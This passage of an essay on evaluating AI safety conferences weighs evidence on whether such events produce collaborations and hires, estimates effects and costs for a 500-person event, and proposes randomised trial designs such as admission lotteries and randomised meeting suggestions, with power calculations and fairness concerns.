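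The shortage may just as easily be of people who can already do the work, in which case introductions won't help much. An employer who needs someone with five years of experience can't fill the post by meeting thirty beginners. Whether a conference produces hires depends on why posts are empty, and we can't learn that from studies of political scientists or chemists. According to a staff member's comment on Li's post, the Centre for Effective Altruism has only recently started to build up its evaluation of effects on careers.

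Counting papers and hires can also miss the most useful results. At the London workshop, an official from the EU AI Office explained how the office was putting the AI Act's code of practice into effect and where safety researchers could strengthen it. If a researcher in the audience later helped the office write a better test, that would not appear in a publication database. Estimates based on coauthorship could therefore be much too low for events that bring together scientists and officials. But counting papers and hires could also make an event look more useful than it is, because a joint paper or a job in AI safety does not necessarily reduce any risk.

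### Displacement, cost and delay

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from the productive chemists who wrote less with some of their local colleagues once flights became cheaper. AI safety has relatively few experienced researchers, and a new project with someone from a conference takes time they would have spent on something else. If 100 newcomers hope to find a mentor and the experienced attendees can take on ten more people in total, better introductions may change who gets a mentor without increasing how many do.

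The same is true of hiring within the field. If a company meets a researcher from a small charity and hires her, the charity has to find someone else. She may be more useful at the company, but a count of hires leaves out the charity's loss. If an event instead persuades a biologist or machine learning engineer to move into AI safety, the loss falls on another field, and a funder who cares mainly about AI safety will reasonably count most of the move as a gain. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection to events for insiders than to events that bring in outsiders. A workshop for insiders is worthwhile mainly if it leads to better matches or better research.

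EA Global and EAGx events cost between $500 and $2,000 per person to run. The 2025 London event had a net cost of about $850 per person, the lowest in several years. EAGxAmsterdam, a smaller event with 517 attendees, cost €387 per person (Herbert, *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*). These figures leave out most of what attendees spend, including their time. A three-day event for 500 people takes 1,500 person-days, some of them at weekends, and an experienced researcher's time may be worth more than her share of the venue cost.

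Grant applications can follow a meeting within weeks, but the political science and Harvard studies counted joint publications that appeared between one and six years later. Such delays may matter in AI safety, because many people in the field doubt that it will have much the same problems in 2032. At the Seoul workshop, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI discussed how automating AI research could make new capabilities arrive faster than safety research and policy can absorb them, but he stressed that nobody knows whether this will happen.

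A funder could allow for this by discounting later results. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance each year that further safety research will come too late to matter. A result after one year then keeps 80 percent of its value, one after four years keeps 41 percent, and one after six years keeps 26 percent. Under this assumption, an event that produces quick hires or speeds up existing projects looks much better than one that leads to new partnerships.

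The delay is probably shorter in AI safety than in political science. AI safety researchers often post their results online as soon as they have them, so a partnership might produce something useful in one year, rather than the four it took to produce a journal article in political science. But collaborators in any field need time to build trust, and faster publication doesn't shorten that time.

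### An event with 500 people

A hypothetical AI safety conference with 500 attendees has 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs of attendees. The table applies two results from other fields to estimate roughly how many collaborations such an event might add.

| Source of the estimate | Calculation | Extra collaborating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled political science meeting, scaled by pairs | 76 ÷ 8.83 million × 124,750 | about 1 |
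| Cancelled political science meeting, scaled by participants | 76 ÷ 4,203 × 500 | about 9 |
| Harvard symposium, with everyone in rooms of 32 | 7,750 pairs in the same room × 0.12% | about 9 |

The first two rows use the same 76 missing collaborations and differ only in the assumption about smaller meetings. Scaling by pairs assumes that any two attendees are as likely to start working together as any two people at the political science meeting. Each of the 500 attendees would then gain far fewer collaborators than a political scientist did, because there are fewer people to meet. Scaling by participants assumes that each attendee gains as many collaborators as a political scientist did.

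Scaling by participants is more realistic, because attendees run out of time long before they have met everyone. The organisers of EA Global London think that more than 10,000 meetings probably took place in 2025. If each involved two people, that is about 12 or 13 meetings per person and less than 1 percent of the 1.27 million possible pairs. At the Amsterdam event, which had a third as many people, attendees reported an average of ten new connections. Meetings and new connections are different measures, but these figures don't suggest that people at a smaller event make proportionally fewer contacts.

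Even so, nine extra collaborations is only a rough guess, because the political science programme listed some people who would not have come and left out others who would. Williams (2012), in *Hurricane crashes APSA conference*, reports that about 6,000 people were expected, and dividing by that number instead lowers the estimate from nine to six. The confidence interval of the adjusted estimate for political science pairs runs from roughly zero to 130, which would give between zero and about 15 extra collaborations.

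The Harvard result also leads to nine, but this is weak support for the number because the two estimates measure different things. The political scientists' collaborations were publications that appeared years later, while the Harvard ones were grant applications within five weeks, many of which may have led to nothing. The political science figure is the effect of holding a four-day meeting, whereas the Harvard figure is the effect of putting two people in the same room when both attended anyway, so it leaves out any other effects of the event and any partners who lost out.

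The match also depends on the choice of 32 people per room, which is close to the number in the Harvard rooms. If the effect on each pair stayed the same, rooms of 16 would give between four and five extra applications, and rooms of 64 would give about 19. But people in a larger room would probably talk to a smaller share of the others, so the effect per pair would fall. The Harvard estimate is also imprecise, with an interval for this event that runs from slightly below zero to about 20 extra applications.

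The same kind of calculation that produced the two estimates of nine gives a much higher number with Scialog's results, so a third study could easily have broken the agreement between them. If the organisers put all 500 people into groups of four for half an hour, 750 pairs would share a group. At Scialog, sharing a mini group was associated with an increase of about 13 percentage points in a pair's chance of writing a proposal together, which would mean around 100 extra pairs. This number is far too high for an ordinary conference, where nobody has to find a partner overnight.

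The illustration is more useful for judging orders of magnitude. If 500 attendees each make ten new contacts, and the contacts are mutual, about 2,500 pairs are newly connected. If the event caused nine extra collaborations, fewer than one in 250 of those pairs worked together because of it. An event can therefore feel very productive to attendees but have only a small effect on how many of them work together.

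At London's net cost of $850 per person, the event would cost $425,000, or about $47,000 for each of the nine collaborations. If it causes only one collaboration, that one costs $425,000. These sums cover only the introductions, and the research would still need funding. An event that produced nine collaborations and nothing else would be hard to justify at this price unless some of them were exceptional. It is easier to justify if it also moves people into the field. One good researcher who spends the next five years on AI safety because of the event could be worth more than all nine collaborations, but the studies of coauthorship don't estimate how often this happens.

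### Small groups, shared interests and a next step

The evidence is better on how to run a conference than on whether to hold one. Once people are in the same building, organizers can change whom they talk to with little effort.

Assigning people to small groups has the firmest support. The Scialog results are fairly strong evidence that such groups affect who works with whom, though not that they increase the total number of collaborations. For an AI safety event that wants to connect people from different hubs or disciplines, changing who works with whom may be enough. Organisers could put a regulator, an engineer and two researchers from different cities in a group and ask them to sketch a project. Nobody has tested whether such groups lead to hires.

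Small groups take time away from talks. The London workshop fitted 34 talks into two days, and FAR.AI put full recordings online. The study of timetable clashes found that talks bring their speakers some citations, which speakers would lose if their talks were cut. But replacing a few of the 34 talks with two half-hour small-group sessions seems worthwhile if the aim is to start collaborations. If the groups changed between sessions, every attendee would have a proper conversation with about six people they might not have chosen to talk to.

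Organisers have much less reason to be confident about matching people with partly overlapping interests. The Harvard result favouring partial overlap depends on very few people, and the short-run result there favoured pairs in the same clinical area.

A sensible default is to introduce people who work on the same problem in different ways. For example, someone who builds tests for deceptive behaviour could meet someone who studies what happens inside a model when it deceives. They have enough in common to understand each other's work, and one may have a method the other lacks. This is a guess that fits most of the results, but organisers shouldn't separate close specialists, since the apparent harm to such pairs at Harvard may well be noise.

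The advice to offer a concrete next step, such as funding, falls in between. At Harvard and at Scialog, everyone could apply for the same grants, so neither study can separate the effect of the money from the effect of the meeting. Money also attracts applicants who have little interest in continuing to work together. The Innovation Labs trial suggests that more proposals don't necessarily lead to lasting ties.

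Even a small grant gives a new pair a reason to start working together soon after the conference. The San Diego workshop included a panel of leading funders of alignment research. Funders could go further and set aside money for short projects by people who have never worked together, as Scialog does, and decide on applications within a few weeks. Restricting the grants to new pairs would avoid paying established partners for work they had already planned, though some of the new pairs would still have met without the event. At an event that is mainly about hiring, employers could offer a real vacancy or a paid trial project that week. This would give people a next step after an introduction, but its effect on hiring is untested.

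## How to measure the effect of an AI safety conference

Organisers of AI safety conferences already decide who attends, who gets help with travel and, at some events, who sits with whom. If they made a few of these decisions by lottery and then tracked everyone in the lottery, they could estimate the effects without relying on a chance event, such as the hurricane that cancelled a political science conference. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for an AI safety conference, or a follow-up of rejected applicants.

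### Evaluations so far

The closest study is Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*. Fodor and Tidmarsh had helped organise EAGxAustralia, an effective altruism conference held in Melbourne in September 2023. They surveyed attendees just before the conference and again about six months later, and compared the changes in their answers with those of non-attendees who had some earlier involvement in effective altruism. Only 78 people answered both surveys, 38 of them attendees.

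The surveys included 20 numerical measures, such as how many people in the community the respondent knew well enough to ask a favour, how high a priority AI risk should be, and when the respondent had last applied to work at an effective altruism organisation. The only significant difference was in donations. Over six months, attendees' donations rose by 43 Australian dollars on average, while the comparison group's fell by 1,263. Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe the conference caused this. Only the first survey covered the end of the Australian financial year, when some people make their one large donation. Most of the difference disappears without the comparison group's three largest donors.

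Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference, which is probably untrue here. At the start, attendees knew about 13 people they could ask for a favour, compared with five in the other group, and they had applied for jobs and grants more recently. Fodor and Tidmarsh think more of the attendees were students. A student about to graduate and an established professional will change in different ways over six months whether or not they go to a conference.

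The lack of other significant results is weak evidence that the conference had no effect. One commenter calculated that the study had about a 23 percent chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference on the survey's scales, the difference we would see if one in five people moved up one point. Fodor and Tidmarsh argue that their survey could have detected an effect because it found clear differences between the groups at the start. But those differences were very large, and a sample big enough to show them could easily miss a smaller change.

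A member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's events team replied that the conferences mainly aim to help people find jobs, opportunities and collaborators, and that much of the value probably comes from a few cases. If a tenth of attendees had benefited greatly, the sample would have included about four of them. The survey also measured engagement more than usefulness. Another commenter already gave away half their income and ran a local group before changing careers to work on biosecurity, so a survey of this kind would barely have registered the change.

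Training programmes for AI safety researchers have a similar gap. *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes had published and found no comparison group, follow-up of rejected applicants or randomisation at any of them. Better evidence may exist but be unpublished. Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, one of the programmes, commented that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results.

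Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described a 2020 survey that asked about 200 people what had helped them get involved in work on the long-term future and have more impact there. Most of them were already involved or interested, so the survey can't show how many people attended the same events and then did something else. *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?* reports that applicants for jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had attended EA Global or a similar retreat had 2.56 times the odds of passing the screening interview compared with those who hadn't. Selection complicates this result too, because EA Global admits people partly for their understanding of effective altruism, which the centre presumably also wants in its staff.

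Organisers rely mostly on what attendees report. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 Years of EA Global*, attendees have reported over 155,000 meaningful connections since 2018, almost nine each, and rate the conferences as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. Herbert lists ten new connections per attendee as a target for the Amsterdam event. Such counts and ratings can't identify a conference's effect, because nobody observed similar people who stayed at home. The counts include pairs who would have met a month later anyway and pairs who never speak again. The ratings do compare the conference with an alternative, but attendees have to imagine that alternative, and those who enjoyed the weekend may underrate it. Wache improved on this by leaving out projects that people said they would have started without the retreat, but the method still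 depends on their guesses.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want a trial to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number needed in each of two equal groups is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

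Here p₁ is the baseline rate, p₂ is the rate with treatment, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If 10 percent of applicants would change jobs without a conference and 15 percent would with one, then n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

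| Trial | Rise to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for places, large effect on job changes | 10% to 20% | 200 people |
| Lottery for places, moderate effect on job changes | 10% to 15% | 680 people |
| Comparison around an admission score | 10% to 15% | 2,700 people |
| Travel grants that raise attendance from 40% to 70% | 12% to 13.5% | 7,800 people |
| Random rooms, joint grant applications | 0.16% to 0.28% | 24,000 pairs |

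### Borderline applicants

A lottery for places is the cleanest way to study a conference's effect on careers. Organisers admit the strongest applicants as usual, reject the weakest and draw lots among those in between. *Have you thought about including randomisation to facilitate evaluation?* gives the example of 500 people applying for 250 places on a coaching programme. The top 150 get places outright, and the next 200 draw lots for the remaining 100. Comparing all the winners, including those who don't turn up, with the losers gives the effect of being offered a place.

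Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest a trial with about 60 borderline applicants. That would be a useful pilot, but with 30 people in each group it could reliably detect only a rise from 10 percent to about 40 percent. EA Global had 3,460 applicants in 2024, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism. If a tenth of them were borderline, it would take about four years to reach 680 people per group. If only 80 percent of the applicants offered a place came, and 10 percent of those turned down went to a similar event, the trial would need twice as many people, so the organisers would have to combine results from EA Global and the EAGx conferences.

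The main flaw of a trial of borderline applicants is that they may benefit more or less than the people the event is meant for. A commenter on Thomas-Walters' article who works with the training programme ML4Good expects its top three participants to often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without help. That is a plausible guess, but the trial can't test it because it leaves out the strongest applicants. A trial of ordinary size would also miss rare successes. To detect a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent in the share of people who start an organisation, each group would need about 4,700 people.

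Organisers who don't want to draw lots could compare applicants just above and just below the admission score, a method called regression discontinuity. In its simplest form, the equation is

Yᵢ = α + τ·Admittedᵢ + β·(Scoreᵢ − c) + εᵢ

Y is the outcome, c is the score needed for admission, and β measures the tendency of people with higher scores to do better anyway. τ is the jump in the outcome at c, which is the effect of admission on someone right at the cut-off. Thomas-Walters proposes this method for training programmes because they already have past applicants' scores and could look up many of those applicants' careers without changing how they admit people.

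This method needs many more people than a lottery because admission is so closely related to the score that their effects are hard to separate. It needs four times as many if scores are spread evenly around the cut-off and outcomes rise or fall with the score in a straight line. It also fails if reviewers adjust scores to get someone in. One person reviews each EA Global application, and one or two others look again at borderline cases. The centre doesn't mention numerical scores when it describes this process, so it might have to start recording them. Each reviewer should record a score before anyone decides whether to admit the applicant.

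### Travel grants

The centre decides on travel support separately from admission, so it could award some grants by lottery among people it has already admitted. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their EA Global tickets because they couldn't afford to attend. Another 360 people did not come to the San Francisco Bay Area or London events after the centre refused them travel support, although some may have had other reasons. Offering money at random is practical in similar settings. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) randomly offered African candidates for graduate study financial help and mentoring with their applications, and enrolment in Europe or North America nearly doubled from 16 percent.

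A grant lottery would show the effect of attending on people who come only if someone pays. This group is interesting because it probably includes many people who live far from a hub. The main flaw is that many people would attend without a grant or stay at home despite one. In the table, attending raises the chance of a job change by five percentage points, but the grant raises attendance by only 30 points, so it raises job changes by 1.5 points. Offering grants only to people who have said they can't otherwise afford to come would widen the gap in attendance between the two groups. If the gap reached 70 points, about 1,400 people per group would be enough to detect the effect.

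### Groups and suggested meetings

Organisers can also admit people as usual and randomise who meets whom, as the Harvard team did. This identifies how being put together affects two attendees. Its main flaw is that it can't show whether the event was worth holding. A collaborator someone meets in their assigned group may also replace another attendee they would otherwise have worked with.

Measuring the effect of weak forms of contact requires large events. A study would need 24,000 pairs in each of two groups, or 48,000 in total. The 200 people at FAR.AI's London workshop would form only 19,900 pairs, and the 300 in San Diego would form 44,850. The groups would also be unequal in practice, because with rooms of 32, only about a tenth of the pairs at a San Diego-sized workshop would share a room. Reaching 80 percent power would therefore take three or four such workshops. By the same calculation,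 the Harvard symposium had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting the effect it reported.

These figures still assume that pairs are independent, so a real trial would probably need more pairs. Researchers can get a valid significance test by rerunning the lottery thousands of times on a computer and checking how often it produces a difference at least as large as the real one. This works only if the organisers choose the actual schedule by lottery, which the Scialog organisers did not do.

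Stronger contact is much easier to study. If sharing a group of four raised the chance of a joint application from 0.2 to 2 percent, about a seventh of the rise at Scialog, a study could detect the effect with about 500 pairs who shared a group and a much larger number who didn't. At an event with 300 people, one half-hour session in groups of four puts 450 pairs together, so two sessions with different groups would be enough.

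Randomising meeting suggestions works well at events where attendees plan their own schedules. The organisers could list 3,000 promising pairs and use the conference app to suggest meetings to a random half. With 1,500 pairs in each half, they would have nearly 80 percent power to detect a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 percent in the share of pairs who collaborate. People would ignore some suggestions and meet some of the withheld partners anyway, so the trial measures the effect of a suggestion, which is smaller than the effect of a meeting. But organisers need to know the effect of a suggestion to decide whether to make them. The trial costs almost nothing and nobody loses a place, so it's the best one to start with.

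### Outcomes and displacement

For pairs of people, the most useful outcomes to record are whether they wrote anything together, including papers they only posted online, and whether they applied for or won a grant together. Joint grant applications and regular calls can show an effect after three months, but joint papers take at least two years to show one.

To measure the effect on individuals, Thomas-Walters suggests recording whether each applicant works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. Researchers can check both without a survey, which the keenest people would be the most likely to answer. They should also record the date of each person's first job in the field, because a conference may bring a career change forward without making it more likely. They should publish their definitions in advance, and whoever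 classifies the jobs shouldn't know who attended.

Two years later, they should count how many of everyone who entered the lottery still work in the field. Counting only those who found jobs can give the wrong answer. Suppose 15 of 100 winners found jobs and 11 still have them, while 10 of 100 losers found jobs and 8 still have them. The winners' retention rate is lower, at 73 percent against 80 percent, but three more winners than losers are working in AI safety.

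Displacement, where attendees take jobs that other people would have gotten, could make even a perfectly run lottery misleading. Suppose 100 winners and 100 losers compete for 25 jobs, and the conference helps the winners, so 15 winners and 10 losers are hired. The trial shows a gain of five percentage points, but 25 people would have been hired without the conference too. If the winners instead take jobs from people outside the trial, the winners do gain, but the trial doesn't record the other people's losses.

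The simplest check is to ask employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, as they fill a post, which other candidates reached the last stage and what they would have done without the person they chose. If they would have hired someone equally good, the conference mostly changed who got the job. It probably added something if the post would otherwise have stayed empty for six months. Managers may overrate the person they chose, so it would also help to record how long similar posts stay vacant.

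To measure joint work, researchers should count each person's papers and grants with all partners, as Campos and colleagues did with political scientists' articles, and count the strongest papers separately. They could also vary the share of borderline applicants who win places, say 30 percent at some conferences and 70 percent at others. If applicants who miss out do worse at conferences where a larger share win places, the winners are probably taking some of their opportunities. This would take dozens of events, so in AI safety the questions to employers are more practical.

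### Fairness, cost and spillover

Many people would find it unfair to lose a place by lottery. A commenter in *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* warns that rejection can make people feel inadequate and push them away from the movement, and that excluding people entirely at random could remove speakers and volunteers. Limiting the lottery to borderline applicants avoids the loss of speakers and volunteers. It may also be at least as fair as the usual process, since reviewers can't reliably rank nearly equal applicants, and organisers can explain the rules before anyone applies.

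However, EA Global accepted 84 percent of applicants in 2024 and says it wants more people to apply, so it doesn't seem to be short of places. A lottery among people it would normally admit would turn some of them away just for the trial. It would be kinder to hold the lottery among applicants it would narrowly reject and admit half of them, so that nobody's chance of admission falls. Even then, if losing the lottery discourages people, the winners will look better by comparison and the trial will overstate the benefit of holding the conference.

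Using past applicants' data raises a different fairness problem, because they gave their details for an admission decision, not for research. Thomas-Walters recommends either asking for fresh consent or formally documenting a legitimate interest, and removing names before the analysis. Future application forms could include a box to tick for consent to research use.

Kidd argues that MATS shouldn't choose weaker participants for the sake of an experiment, because mentors' time is scarce and very powerful AI may be only a few years away. This is a serious objection for a programme where each participant gets months of attention. It is weaker for a conference, where a borderline attendee takes up perhaps a few half-hour meetings. Comparing past applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff avoids this problem, because it doesn't change who attends.

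Measuring the effect would also be fairly inexpensive. Fodor and Tidmarsh put the full cost of their study at about 10,000 Australian dollars. Paying 1,360 lottery participants $50 each to answer a follow-up survey would cost $68,000. EA Global cost about $1,600 per attendee in 2024 and had 2,294 different attendees, according to *CEA is growing again*, so the total for the year was at least $3.7 million. The survey payments would be less than 2 percent of that, although staff time would add to the cost.

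People who don't attend may still benefit from the conference. A lottery winner may tell a friend who lost about a vacancy, or introduce him to someone she met there. This makes the two groups more alike, so the measured effect is too small. Researchers can ask applicants in advance which other applicants they know, then check whether losers who know several winners do better than losers who know none. Where many applicants come from the same university group or employer, the organisers could draw lots for the whole group. Winners would then pass fewer benefits to losers, but colleagues tend to have similar careers, so the trial would need more people. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' outcomes, it would need about 820 people on each side instead of 680.
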